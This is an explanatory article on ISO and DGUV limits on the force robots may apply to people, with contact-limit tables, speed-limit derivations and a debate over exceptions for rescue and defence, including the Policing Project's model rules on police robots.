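# Limits on the force robots may use on people, and the exception for protecting life

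## What counts as force, and which rules cover which robots

Rules on robot force limit how hard a machine with a body may push, grip, strike or hold a person. Most of these rules are in technical safety standards, which engineers wrote to prevent injuries, first from factory arms and later from robots that work among the public. A newer dispute is whether robots should be allowed to exceed these limits when someone will otherwise die or come to serious harm. Some people would apply the same limits whatever a robot is for. Others reject any deliberate force by robots, or accept it only as a last resort under human control. Still others would let robots defend or rescue people on their own judgement.

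### Force, pressure and contact

Force is a push or a pull, measured in newtons. One newton is about the weight of a small apple. Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on, so the same push can be harmless or injurious depending on the shape of what delivers it. A rule that limited only force would not account for this difference. For example, 50 newtons applied through a flat palm of 100 square centimetres produce a pressure of 0.5 newtons per square centimetre, but the same force applied through a metal edge of one square centimetre produces 50 newtons per square centimetre.

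The duration of contact also matters. When a moving part hits someone, the average force equals the momentum the part loses divided by the time it takes to lose it. A robot hand with an effective mass of two kilograms, moving at one metre per second, exerts an average of 200 newtons if it stops within a hundredth of a second, but only 20 if padding stretches the stop to a tenth. Engineers therefore distinguish *transient contact* from *quasi-static contact*. Transient contact is a short impact after which the body part is free to recoil, as when a robot arm knocks a person's hand aside. Quasi-static contact clamps or presses a body part so that it cannot move away, as when the arm pins the hand against a table.

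The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes the main rules on what counts as force and which robots they cover. A *contact limit* is the highest force or pressure that a standard gives for robot contact with a particular part of the body. Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) has an annex of these limits for quasi-static and transient contact. ISO labels the annex "informative", meaning that it gives guidance rather than requirements. *Power and force limiting* (PFL) is a way of running a robot near people that allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below the contact limits.

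ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft standard for robots outside factories, defines contact as "zero distance" between a robot and an object, people included. Handshakes and collisions both count. For injury and blame, it matters more whether the robot's task calls for the contact. Steadying an old man as he gets out of a chair is intended contact, while an arm that swings round and hits a passer-by makes accidental contact. The draft roughly makes this distinction, with one clause on collisions and another on physical contact during human-robot interaction.

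Two more of the draft's definitions bear on force that protects someone. "Allowed contact" is any contact that the manufacturer permits, and the definition doesn't mention the person being touched. A "hazardous force" is one that creates "an unacceptable risk", with no numerical threshold. Neither definition includes a rule for weighing the injury a robot causes against the injury it prevents, so by themselves they don't establish an exception for bruising someone's arm to save a life.

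### Rescue force and defensive force

*Protective force* is force that a robot applies to a person to prevent death or serious injury to that person or someone else. It is always intended contact, but unlike the helping hand at the chair, it may come without warning, and the person may not want it.

*Rescue force* is protective force used for the good of the person touched. For example, if a pedestrian steps in front of a bus, a delivery robot might pull her back by the arm. *Defensive force* is protective force used on one person to protect another. If one care home resident starts beating another with a walking stick, a robot might hold the attacker's wrist until staff arrive.

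The robot may grip an arm in nearly the same way in both cases, but the justification is quite different. The pedestrian is bruised but survives, so the question is whether being bruised to save her life is good for her, and most people would assume that she would agree to it. The man with the stick is held for someone else's benefit. To justify holding him, the robot (or whoever controls it) has to be right about who is attacking whom, since a mistake would mean using force on an innocent person, possibly the victim. He is also likely to fight back, so the force needed depends on his strength as well as his weight.

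A robot attempting a rescue can mistakenly grab someone who was in no danger. Rescue can also resemble force against an attacker. Holding a person back from a suicidal jump counts as rescue force because it serves the person being held, yet that person may resist as hard as any attacker and may reject the help outright. Arguments from presumed consent work well for the distracted pedestrian but much less well in this case.

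### What a safety standard is

A safety standard is a set of agreed technical requirements for a type of product. According to the August issue of ISO's bulletin, *ISO Update* (ISO, 2026), a technical committee first studies a committee draft. Once its members reach consensus, the text goes to ISO's national member bodies as a draft international standard, which needs the approval of at least 75 per cent of those voting. A final draft then goes to a confirmation vote with the same threshold. The requirements in a draft can still change, so the stage matters to anyone relying on the text.

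Standards are not law, but the market makes companies comply with them, according to Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, an American trade association for the automation industry. She told an industry conference that once customers or regulators ask for certification, a manufacturer has to follow the standard. ZDNet Korea reported her remarks in *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, a February 2026 article on safety standards for humanoid robots.

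Regulation can give voluntary standards legal weight. The European Union's machinery law sets out essential safety requirements in general terms and leaves the engineering detail to standards. If the European Commission accepts a standard for this purpose and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. ISO drafted the service-robot standard with this use in mind, and included one annex relating it to the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, and another relating it to the Directive's successor, the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230. A manufacturer may still prove safety another way, so the voluntary system would not in itself forbid a company to build a robot that pulls a person harder than a contact limit allows. The company would lose the presumption and have to make its own case for the robot's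 safety to regulators and customers.

Machinery standards are also ranked. Type-A standards set general principles for all machines, type-B standards cover one aspect of safety across many machines, and type-C standards cover one kind of machine. Where they differ, the type-C standard takes precedence for machines built to it. The industrial and service-robot standards are both type C, so a stricter limit in either would override permission for protective force in a more general document.

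Under these standards, much of the protection depends on the robot's control system. A *safety function* is a control function, such as a force limit or a stop, whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Its *performance level* (PL) is a reliability grade from a to e, with e the most reliable, based on the function's rate of dangerous failures per hour. For example, Mantis Robotics (2026), a Californian manufacturer, claims in a press release that its factory arm has 47 built-in safety functions, all certified to PL d. A *protective stop* is an automatic stop that the control system triggers to prevent harm, after which operation can resume. ISO distinguishes it from the emergency stop and from the ordinary stop at the end of a task.

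These definitions complicate a protective exception. If a robot's force limit triggers a protective stop, the robot at the kerb halts mid-pull, with the pedestrian still in front of the bus. To avoid that, the designer has to add a function that recognises the emergency and lifts the limit. Because a failure of that function could release full force onto someone who is in no danger, it would also be a safety function under the definition above and would need its own performance level.

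### Which document covers which robot

ISO 10218 governs robots in factories and warehouses. ISO published a revised version in February 2025. Part 1 of *Robotics — Safety requirements* treats the robot as an incomplete machine, an arm and controller with no tool or job yet. Part 2 covers the finished application, including the robot, gripper, workpiece, program and surroundings. Both parts absorbed requirements from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot" from Part 2, on the ground that only an application can be validated as collaborative. For example, the same arm may be safe when it hands over tissue boxes but not when it hands over knives.

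Part 2 assumes a workplace that keeps the public out and admits only working adults, so the assessor knows who may be touched and roughly where. A home or a street is an *unstructured environment*, meaning that the assessor did not know its layout, objects and people when assessing the robot.

ISO 13482 covers robots in such places. The 2014 edition was the first standard to set safety requirements for personal care robots, and the market has since grown and split into many types of machine, according to a notice of the revision from BSI, the British standards body. The second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and professional service robots generally. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, according to its entry in a public standards catalogue, and the text was still in the approval phase in June 2026. The 2014 edition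 applies until ISO publishes the new one.

Humanoids fit neither standard neatly. Most are *dynamically stable robots*, which fall over if their balance control or power stops. ISO 25785-1, a safety standard in development, will cover them along with four-legged and wheeled balancing machines, but only in workplaces closed to the public. For other settings, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. The project was approved in May 2025 and was at the committee-draft stage in June 2026. ZDNet Korea reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries have joined and that publication is planned for about May 2028.

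ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is still a working draft. It is meant to collect requirements common to industrial and service robots. Because it is a type-B standard, the type-C standards would take precedence over it.

| Document | Robots covered | Status | Exclusions that bear on protective force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Industrial robots, as incomplete machines | Published February 2025 | Law enforcement; military (defence); medical robots; healthcare robots; lifting or transporting people |
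| ISO 10218-2:2025 | Industrial robot applications and cells | Published February 2025 | Law enforcement; military (defence); medical; healthcare of a person; lifting or transporting people |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Personal and professional service robots | Final draft in June 2026 | In the 2024 draft: "military or public force application robots"; robots as medical devices |
| ISO 25785-1 | Dynamically stable industrial mobile robots | Committee draft in June 2026 | All use in non-industrial environments; robots whose travel an operator alone controls |
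| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft | Defence and military; medical devices; transporting or lifting people |

### What the exclusions do

When a standard excludes a use, it sets no requirements for that use, and a manufacturer cannot cite the standard as evidence that the use is safe. The exclusion neither forbids nor permits the use. A police force that sends an industrial arm on a mobile base into a building breaks no rule of ISO 10218, because the standard's limits do not apply. Any limits on the robot must come from police policy or the general law on the use of force.

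The published industrial standard and the service-robot draft both exclude the robots of police and soldiers, the people whom societies already authorise to use force on others, so neither document covers those robots' use of defensive force. The draft's phrase "public force" most naturally means the police and similar arms of the state. It is less clear whether the draft covers a private security company's patrol robot. The phrase does not plainly exclude one, and if the draft does cover it, the ordinary requirements on contact would apply.

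The ISO 25874 working draft differs here because its summary excludes defence and military robots but does not mention law enforcement. If the published standard keeps that wording, it could be the first general ISO safety standard in this group of documents to cover police robots. The omission may not be deliberate, though, and a summary of an early draft is weak evidence of what the final standard will cover.

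ISO lists the hazards of "handling or lifting or transporting people" among those that Part 1 of ISO 10218 does not cover. The exclusion applies to rescues, since dragging an unconscious worker away from a fire is handling a person, and carrying her out is lifting and transporting one. A factory robot may therefore comply with the standard in all its normal work, even though the standard contains no requirements for rescuing someone.

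The service-robot draft has similar gaps. It has no requirements for transporting people or for robots taking part in road traffic. The draft covers the robot at the kerb while it carries parcels along the pavement, but has no specific requirements for the robot once it steps into the road after the pedestrian.

Remote control creates another gap. The one standard that ISO is writing for dynamically stable (balancing) robots excludes machines whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. Many proposals for protective force call for such an operator so that a person decides when to use force. A humanoid that a person steers throughout would therefore fall outside the standard, even in a factory.

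### No exception in the public text

For the robots that remain in scope, the public parts of these standards contain no exception allowing more force when a life is at stake. The table of contents for Part 2 of ISO 10218 runs from risk assessment through stopping, guards and grippers to validation, and none of its headings refers to rescue, defence or protective force. The contents of Part 1 and of the service-robot draft have no such heading either.

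A few headings could suggest an exception for protecting life. In Part 2, the clause on overriding protective devices belongs to the rules on safeguards around the robot cell, and the entry on abnormal and emergency situations belongs to the requirements for the instruction handbook. In the service-robot draft, "Moving robot in emergency situations" is listed under the control-system requirements and probably concerns people moving a robot out of the way, not a robot moving people. The clause on "Autonomous decisions and actions" is the most plausible place for an exception, since a rescue without an operator would be an autonomous decision. But its subheadings are the standard ones the draft also uses for noise, batteries and electrostatic charge: safe design, safeguarding, information for use, and verification.

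ISO sells the full texts, and Part 2 alone is 223 pages long and costs 227 Swiss francs, according to ISO's product page. The finding therefore rests on the scope clauses, the tables of contents, and the forewords and opening definitions that ISO releases as samples. A sentence in the paid text could still qualify it, but that seems unlikely. Permission to exceed contact limits would change what manufacturers have to design and what laboratories have to test, and ISO lists the main changes in each foreword. Those lists include cybersecurity, functional safety, collaborative applications and riding in lifts, but not protective force.

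The first hard cases will be robots with more than one job. The 2024 service-robot draft applies to a robot with several intended uses if any one of them falls within its scope. A household assistant that its maker also advertises as a guard would therefore be covered because it fetches and carries. Its maker would have to meet the ordinary requirements on contact, and the public text does not relax them when guarding means holding a burglar by the arm.

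## Safety standards: the same contact limits whatever the robot's purpose

Safety standards set a contact limit for each region of the body, whatever the robot's purpose. The same limits apply whether a robot is reaching for a screw, reaching for a child about to fall downstairs or holding a burglar. ISO doesn't defend this choice in its public texts, perhaps because its committees were thinking about accidental collisions and never had to. Still, the method itself gives strong grounds for defending it.

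The same force and pressure have the same effect on the body, whatever the reason for them. An engineer who knows the highest permitted force can choose the padding, cap the speed and drive the robot against a measuring instrument to check whether it complies. If the limit depended on purpose, the robot would also have to judge on the spot who was in danger and whether force would help. Nobody can list every situation that a robot might classify as an emergency, though an engineer can list the places where its arm might trap a hand.

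### How power and force limiting works

Part 2 of ISO 10218 describes three ways for people and robots to share a workspace, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*. Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, wrote the article for IBF Solutions, which sells safety-engineering software. In hand-guided control, a person steers the arm by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as someone approaches. Only the third, power and force limiting (PFL), allows for contact between a moving robot and a person.

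The engineer starts by listing the contacts that could happen. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives typical examples, such as a worker reaching into the work area by reflex, leaning over to see what the robot is doing, or grabbing at a falling part. The list has to include foreseeable mistakes as well as intended work. The eyes and larynx must never be a point of contact, and the layout should keep the whole head out of the robot's reach.

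The engineer then classifies each contact as quasi-static or transient. Under ISO/TS 15066, contact is quasi-static if it lasts longer than half a second, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of the limits and the reasoning behind them. A robot that grips a pedestrian's arm and pulls for a full second is therefore making quasi-static contact, and the lower of the two limits applies. A single collision can include both kinds of contact, such as a brief impact followed by a push or a clamp.

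The third step is to look up the pressure and force limits for the body region. The contact fails if it exceeds either. The pressure limit protects against edges and points. The force limit matters more for broad or padded surfaces, which may feel soft on the skin but still overload the tissue underneath. DGUV adds that the robot must not knock the worker over.

If a contact exceeds a limit, the engineer lowers the robot's force and speed settings. If the pressure is still too high, the engineer has to change the robot's design, for example by enlarging the contact surfaces, adding padding or using an elastic gripper.

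The table gives the limits for nine of the twelve body regions, as DGUV prints them. Where DGUV lists several points within a region, the pressure column shows the range. The last column gives the stiffness DGUV assigns to each region for measurements.

| Body region | Pressure, quasi-static (N/cm²) | Force, quasi-static (N) | Force, transient (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | None given | 150 |
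| Face | 110 | 65 | None given | 75 |
| Neck | 140–210 | 150 | 300 | 50 |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 280 | 25 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 | 10 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 190–220 | 150 | 300 | 30 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 180–190 | 160 | 320 | 40 |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 | 75 |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 | 440 | 50 |

The transient limits for both force and pressure are twice the quasi-static ones, except at the head, where DGUV gives no transient limit. A force of 160 newtons on the forearm is roughly the weight of a 16-kilogram suitcase.

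Whether a contact reaches the force limit or the pressure limit first depends on its area. At the breastbone, the transient limits are 280 newtons and 240 newtons per square centimetre. If the pressure is evenly spread, a contact of about 1.2 square centimetres reaches both limits together, while a smaller one reaches the pressure limit first and a larger one the force limit. Zanella and colleagues suggest that an engineer who knows the true contact area can raise the force limit in proportion, so that doubling the area from one to two square centimetres doubles the permitted speed. That conflicts with DGUV's account, in which the force limit is a separate maximum that protects deeper tissue. DGUV's account is probably more reliable, because DGUV commissioned the research behind the pressure limits and its institute compiled the force limits.

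### What moved into ISO 10218-2, and what it binds

ISO published these limits in ISO/TS 15066 in 2016 and moved them into Annex M of ISO 10218-2 in 2025, apparently without changing the values. Zanella and colleagues report that Annex M kept the limits for both kinds of contact unchanged, and they treat the two documents as interchangeable on this point. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new editions clause by clause and describes an annex with limits for 29 places on the body, the same number as in DGUV's table.

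Power and force limiting (PFL) is now in the standard's main text, as clause 5.14.6, so its requirements bind any company that claims to comply. Hartmann and colleagues note that clause 6.3.3 also requires the integrator (the company that turns a robot, gripper and program into a working application) to measure forces and pressures during contact. The instruction handbook must state the limits, contact areas and effective masses. According to IBF Solutions, the European Commission cited both parts of the standard in the Official Journal in September 2026, so machinery that follows them is now presumed to comply with the Machinery Directive.

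The numbers are still guidance, because ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) labels Annex M, which contains them, informative. An integrator must limit and measure force, but exceeding a figure in the annex may not automatically breach the standard. The integrator would presumably have to justify the higher figure in the risk assessment, with a reason good enough to satisfy a certifier. Saving a life might be one, although the public text contains no guidance on how a certifier should assess it.

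### From a force limit to a speed limit

An impact may be over before the control system can react, so the engineer must limit the robot's speed in advance. Zanella and colleagues give the full calculation, which treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass, *m_R*, is the part of the robot's inertia that the person feels at the point of contact. The other, *m_H*, is the effective mass of the body part. The spring, with stiffness *k*, represents the tissue.

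When the robot compresses the tissue by a distance *x*, the force is *F = kx* and the stored energy is *½kx²*. Substituting *x = F/k* gives the energy in terms of force:

*E = F² / 2k*

With the permitted force in place of *F*, this is the most energy that the body part may absorb.

That energy comes from the robot's motion. Suppose that the robot arrives at speed *v* and the person is standing still. At the moment of greatest compression, the robot and the body part move together, and conservation of momentum gives their shared speed as *m_R v / (m_R + m_H)*. The kinetic energy that has gone into the tissue by then is the robot's original energy minus the energy of the two masses moving together, which works out as

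*E = ½μv²*, where *μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)*

The quantity *μ* is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. Setting the two expressions for *E* equal gives the speed limit:

*v = F / √(kμ)*

ISO/TS 15066 derives the same formula by assuming that the tissue dissipates all the energy it absorbs. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary. The force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, so whether the tissue springs back afterwards does not affect the limit.

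For example, a robot arm might have 20 kilograms of moving parts and carry a two-kilogram load. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass as half the moving mass plus the load, which gives 12 kilograms. If the arm strikes a standing worker in the chest, the transient limit is 280 newtons and the stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre. The permitted energy is therefore 280² / (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules, roughly what a one-kilogram bag of sugar gains by falling 16 centimetres. Combining the robot's effective mass with the chest's, which is 40 kilograms, gives a reduced mass of 9.2 kilograms and a speed limit of about 0.58 metres per second, less than half of walking pace.

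The force and stiffness in this example match DGUV's table. The 40-kilogram mass is the least certain input, but raising it to 75 kilograms only lowers the speed limit to 0.55 metres per second.

The robot's mass is a bigger source of error. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the half-the-mass rule was often stricter than necessary, which reduced productivity, but in some arm positions it underestimated the effective mass and so allowed too high a speed. A more exact formula uses the arm's posture and the direction of impact.

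The formula applies to a robot that hits someone while coasting. If the robot keeps pushing or pulling after contact, its motors add force, and force monitoring limits that force instead. When a robot uses protective force, the speed limit therefore determines how fast it may reach for someone, and the quasi-static limit determines how hard it may then hold on.

### The case against a limit that depends on purpose

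An engineer can check the result of every step of this procedure. The limits are known before the robot arrives, and a second engineer with the same list of contacts should reach roughly the same answer. Under DGUV's rules, an engineer measuring contact may count a limit on force or speed only if it is a safety function. The engineer must switch off all other restrictions for the test or assume the worst case.

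A manufacturer might want to allow 160 newtons on the forearm in normal use and 500 in an emergency. Unless the function that detects the emergency qualifies as a safety function, the engineer has to assume that the robot can apply 500 newtons at any time, so the robot fails the safety assessment.

Qualifying would be hard, because DGUV's guide requires performance level (PL) d for the safety functions used in PFL. Under ISO 13849-1, the general standard on safety-related control systems, PL d means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. For the emergency function, that would mean less than one false alarm in about 114 years of continuous running. Even this comparison understates the difficulty, because engineers developed performance levels mainly for faults in components and control systems. A camera and its software can work exactly as designed and still mistake a hug for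 an assault.

Mistakes are also less serious under a uniform limit. If a care home robot takes hold of the wrong resident, a cap on grip force keeps the harm small. A limit that depends on the robot's purpose removes that cap just when the robot is relying on its own judgement of the situation.

The procedure also requires judgement, and its defenders can overstate how objective it is. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) compares several readings of the specification for a robot that strikes a hand. On one reading, the engineer uses the hand's own effective mass. On another, something behind the hand stops it moving, so the engineer treats the hand's mass as infinite. For a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and the 12-kilogram robot from the earlier example, the specification's stiffness and transient force limit permit a speed of about 1.35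 metres per second on the first reading and only 0.30 on the second. The paper treats the constrained hand as the more realistic case, but the specification has no model for it.

A disagreement that large is awkward for a method valued mainly for its consistency. But the engineer can settle it beforehand, with the workbench in view and time to be cautious, whereas a robot considering emergency force has to decide while someone is in danger.

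These arguments support limits that do not depend on the robot's own judgement, but they give much weaker support for any particular figure. ISO could set a higher fixed limit for rescue robots, and a laboratory could test it the same way. Part 1 of ISO 10218 already distinguishes robots by what they can do. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Class I covers robots with a moving mass of up to 10 kilograms, a force of up to 50 newtons and a speed of up to 250 millimetres per second. The safety functions of Class I robots need only PL b, while those of all other robots need PL d. A higher limit for rescue robots would be a departure because it would reduce the protection of the person touched, but it would not require the robot to judge anyone's intentions. Whether ISO should set one depends partly on what the present limits protect people from.

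### Whose pain set the limits

The pressure limits come from an experiment that DGUV commissioned at the University of Mainz. The researchers pressed a small probe against 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body, slowly increasing the load until each person reported that the pressure had become painful. According to DGUV, the subjects came from industry and the general public.

For each point, the published limit is the third quartile of the results. If the term has its usual meaning, three-quarters of the measured thresholds were at or below the limit, so most of the volunteers would have felt some pain at the permitted pressure. For the typical subject, the limit is slightly above the pressure at which pain begins, although people often describe the limits as a guarantee against pain.

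The force limits come from a review of 180 published sources by IFA, DGUV's occupational safety institute. IFA looked for the loads at which very slight injuries begin, below level 1 (minor injury) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a web page on the history of the limits, gives swelling and small bruises as examples of the onset of injury.

The doubling for short impacts had the weakest evidence. The Mainz experiment tested only slow pressure, so the factor of two came from earlier literature. DGUV says those sources gave multipliers of at least two and usually more, so it considers the figure cautious.

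In two follow-up projects, IFA and the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation tested actual impacts on people with blunt and semi-sharp impactors, including pendulum blows to the forearm. This let them check the literature-based limits and estimated multipliers against measured values. DGUV reports that the results have gone to the standards committees for the next revision. If Zanella and colleagues are right that the 2025 annex kept the old values, the published limits do not yet reflect the new ones.

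In South Korea, Park, Han and colleagues built a collision rig and measured the pain thresholds of 90 men at 15 places on the body, three times each (*Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, 2019). Han, Park and colleagues later measured the force at which impacts become painful, which the 2016 specification had only estimated (*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, 2024).

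The main weakness of this evidence is its narrow range of subjects. The Mainz subjects were healthy adults, and Park and colleagues tested only men. That is reasonable for ISO 10218, which assumes a workplace of working adults, but much less so for a care home. An 85-year-old on blood thinners may bruise at a pressure that a factory worker barely notices. She may also have lost feeling in her hands, in which case she could be injured before she feels pain, and a limit based on the pain threshold would not protect her.

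Even among adults, pain thresholds vary with more than the body region. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, a 2026 paper written to help develop a collision dummy, cites research in which obese people had significantly lower thresholds. A single number for the chest therefore averages over people with different thresholds. According to the paper, the threshold also depends on the size of the contact surface and on whether the load is a steady pressure or a brief blow.

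ISO's service-robot committee seems aware of the problem. In a footnote in its 2024 draft, it tells anyone applying certain other standards to consider whether the data suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". Those standards cover approach speeds and ergonomic design, but the same concern applies to contact limits.

### Is pain the right place to stop?

An obvious objection to the limits is that they rule out causing pain even when there is no injury. A pedestrian would gladly accept a sore arm to be pulled from the path of a bus, and a rule that stops a robot from doing this has its priorities wrong.

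The objection is stronger against the pressure limits than against the force limits. The force limits are already based on injury, so a robot that exceeds 160 newtons on a forearm risks causing swelling and bruises. Anyone who argues for protective force above these limits therefore has to defend causing minor injuries, not only discomfort, though that may be easy when the alternative is death.

The purpose of the limits also explains why they are so low. Because collisions can't be ruled out in shared work, DGUV aims to keep the strain on the worker low and tolerable. The worker gains nothing from being hit by the robot, whereas a person hurt by force used in a rescue also benefits from it. The reasons for setting the limits so low therefore don't apply to a rescue, even if the reasons for having a fixed limit do.

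Engineers reply that nobody knows where to set a higher limit. Zanella and colleagues review the research on injury thresholds and find little accurate data on mild injury. Most existing data come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructions of accidents, and concern severe injuries such as skull fractures. Volunteers can report when pressure starts to hurt, but no ethics board would let researchers increase it until a bone breaks. Researchers use pain as a stand-in for injury because they assume that pain comes first. Park and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and it is probably right for most healthy adults.

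For *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022), Han, Park and colleagues pressed a device against 29 parts of the body in 40 healthy men and recorded both the onset of pain and the most pain each man could bear. The second measurement could be a starting point for a higher limit on protective force. It would need care, because the volunteers sat still, knew what was coming and could presumably end the test. Someone whom a robot grabs without warning will twist and pull, which can injure a shoulder even at a grip force that doesn't harm the skin.

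Some researchers would rather limit energy than force, since an energy limit doesn't require a detailed model of the contact. Zanella and colleagues point out that energy alone predicts pain poorly. A needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different results. A higher limit for emergencies would therefore need its own pressure limit, and probably its own experiments, before engineers could use it.

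### Stopping, letting go and being moved

Nearly all of the standards' provisions for people in danger deal with danger caused by the robot itself, so the remedy is to make the robot stop or let go.

Every industrial robot application needs an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and a protective stop. According to IBF Solutions, the default reliability is performance level (PL) c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop. A designer may use other levels after a more thorough risk assessment. DGUV adds that there must be enough emergency stop devices and that they must be easy to reach.

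Stopping a robot can make things worse for someone it has already trapped. Mechanical brakes usually hold a halted arm in place, so a hand caught under the gripper stays trapped. DGUV therefore requires that people always have a way to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. But releasing the brakes may let a heavy arm drop. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of Part 1 requires the arm to stay in a safe position when the power fails, and explicitly covers gravity and stored energy.

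ISO's contents list for Part 2 includes a clause on "Movement without drive power" and a matching entry for the instruction handbook, so that people can move a robot that has lost power. Another clause, on preventing trapping "within the safeguarded space", is listed under the layout requirements. It most likely deals with a worker shut inside the robot's enclosure rather than a hand caught in its gripper.

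Clause 6.10 of the service-robot draft, on moving a robot in an emergency, probably also refers to people moving the robot. If a delivery robot stalls in a corridor during a fire, for example, staff need to be able to push it aside without waiting for a technician.

Most of these provisions are harmless or helpful for a robot that rescues someone. A pedestrian whom the robot has pulled to safety should be able to get free of it. But the provisions can conflict with defensive force. If the care home robot is holding the man with the walking stick, a release that anyone in its grip can use would let him free himself too. Removing the release would prevent that, but an innocent person whom the robot seized by mistake would then have no way out. DGUV wrote its rule for factories and excludes service robots from its guide, so the conflict does not yet arise formally, but a standard for robots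 that restrain people would have to resolve it.

### What the service-robot draft adds

Three clauses of the 2024 service-robot draft bear on deliberate force. The one on force control can be little more than a few paragraphs long. In ISO's contents list, it and the clauses on stability control, singularity protection (avoiding arm positions in which control breaks down) and moving the robot in an emergency all begin on page 57, and the next clause starts on page 58. A few paragraphs are enough to require the robot to keep its force within safe bounds, but hardly enough to set different limits for different purposes.

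The clause on physical contact during human-robot interaction begins on page 32, and the next clause begins on page 33. The clause on autonomous decisions and actions runs from page 34 to page 35. Its title suggests that it covers hazards from a robot's wrong decisions, which worry critics of purpose-dependent limits. A clause that short could require manufacturers to reduce these hazards, but it could not give much detail on when a robot may decide to use force on someone.

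The draft also covers wearable robots, such as powered suits that help people lift or walk. It has a separate clause on "Hazards caused by assistive forces", so force meant to help is still controlled. It defines a "low-power wearable robot" as one that its user can overpower. That is a sensible measure of safety for a suit, but a robot that an attacker can overpower, though safer for the attacker, is of little use to the victim.

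The draft's introduction states that hazards differ from robot to robot and allows protective measures other than those in the text, provided that a risk assessment determines what is needed instead. A manufacturer might try to use this provision to justify a harder grip in emergencies.

That argument could extend to the clause on control systems. To decide how reliable a safety function must be, the manufacturer considers the severity of the possible harm, its probability and the chance of avoiding it. All three concern harm from the robot, and the approaching bus is not one of the robot's hazards. The manufacturer would therefore have to count the bruised arm in full, but could not count the death that a hard pull would prevent.

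## The case against any deliberate force by robots

Limits on contact do not settle whether a robot should ever use force on purpose. Some lawyers, ethicists, civil-liberties groups and robot makers think it should not, though few of them would forbid all deliberate contact. Most object to weapons, threats and force against a person's will, and some would allow rescue. They also disagree about why force is wrong, which matters because some of their objections would no longer apply if policing or technology improved.

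### The Policing Project's model rules

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, has written model rules that would stop police agencies from using robots "to deploy force against a person". An agency could not arm a robot for use against people, use one in a way "reasonably likely to cause death or injury", or use one to physically threaten someone.

The ban on likely injury extends the rules to robots without weapons. For example, it prohibits an officer from driving an unarmed bomb-disposal robot into a suspect's legs, because the impact would probably injure him. The ban also covers accessories and payloads, so police could not avoid it by attaching an explosive to an ordinary robot, as officers in Dallas did in 2016.

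The Policing Project gives two reasons for a moratorium on robotic force. First, American police lack effective oversight and the law often shields them from liability, which makes robotic force "unreasonably risky at this time". Second, researchers know too little about how such robots affect people and their rights. Both reasons apply to pepper spray as well as bullets, so the moratorium includes less-lethal weapons, even though supporters of these weapons argue that they could replace gunfire.

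The Policing Project suggests that the moratorium might last until a task force has studied the question. The task force would examine the products on sale, set criteria for safety and accuracy, and find out what people think in the places where police would most likely use the robots. It would also propose changes to the law, including an end to immunity for reckless or negligent conduct that injures someone. If a state did all this and the research was reassuring, both grounds would give it little reason to keep the moratorium.

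### Why the contact rule permits rescue but not defence

Under a separate rule on physical contact "outside of intentional use of force", a police robot should not deliberately touch a person without consent, push an object against them or block their way. There are exceptions for search and rescue, "when necessary to protect that person's safety", and for keeping people from "coming into contact with a hazard".

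The word "that" in the exception refers to the person whom the robot touches or obstructs, so the exception covers force used to rescue that person but not force used to defend someone else. A robot may drag an unconscious man out of a flooded house, but it may not pin a man to the floor to stop him stabbing his wife.

The exception for hazards is looser. It probably applies outside search and rescue too, so a police robot could block a footpath near a gas leak or pull a pedestrian back from a bus. It could also hold a man back from a suicidal jump, even if he fought it. The moratorium would still forbid a robot from holding an attacker with a knife, because that is force against a person on any ordinary meaning, and the contact rule doesn't cover intentional force. Someone might argue that the attacker is himself a hazard, and that holding him keeps other people from coming into contact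 with that hazard. The wording doesn't quite exclude this argument, since it refers to "individuals" and not to "that person".

The moratorium may restrict rescue too. Suppose a robot can free a driver from a burning car only with a pull that will probably dislocate her shoulder. The contact rule allows the robot to take hold of her, but the ban on likely injury has no exception for rescue and seems to forbid the pull. The Policing Project was probably thinking of coercion when it wrote the ban, and a sympathetic reader would apply it only to coercion. A legislature that adopted the text would still have to decide whether the ban covers rescue.

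### Asaro on judgement

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School, objects to automating the decision to use force. Normally, designers of robots that deal with people try to reduce harm, but the designer of an armed police robot has to make it harm the right person at the right moment. Asaro calls this the "deadly design problem" in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016) and asks researchers to stop designing robots that use violent and lethal force on people.

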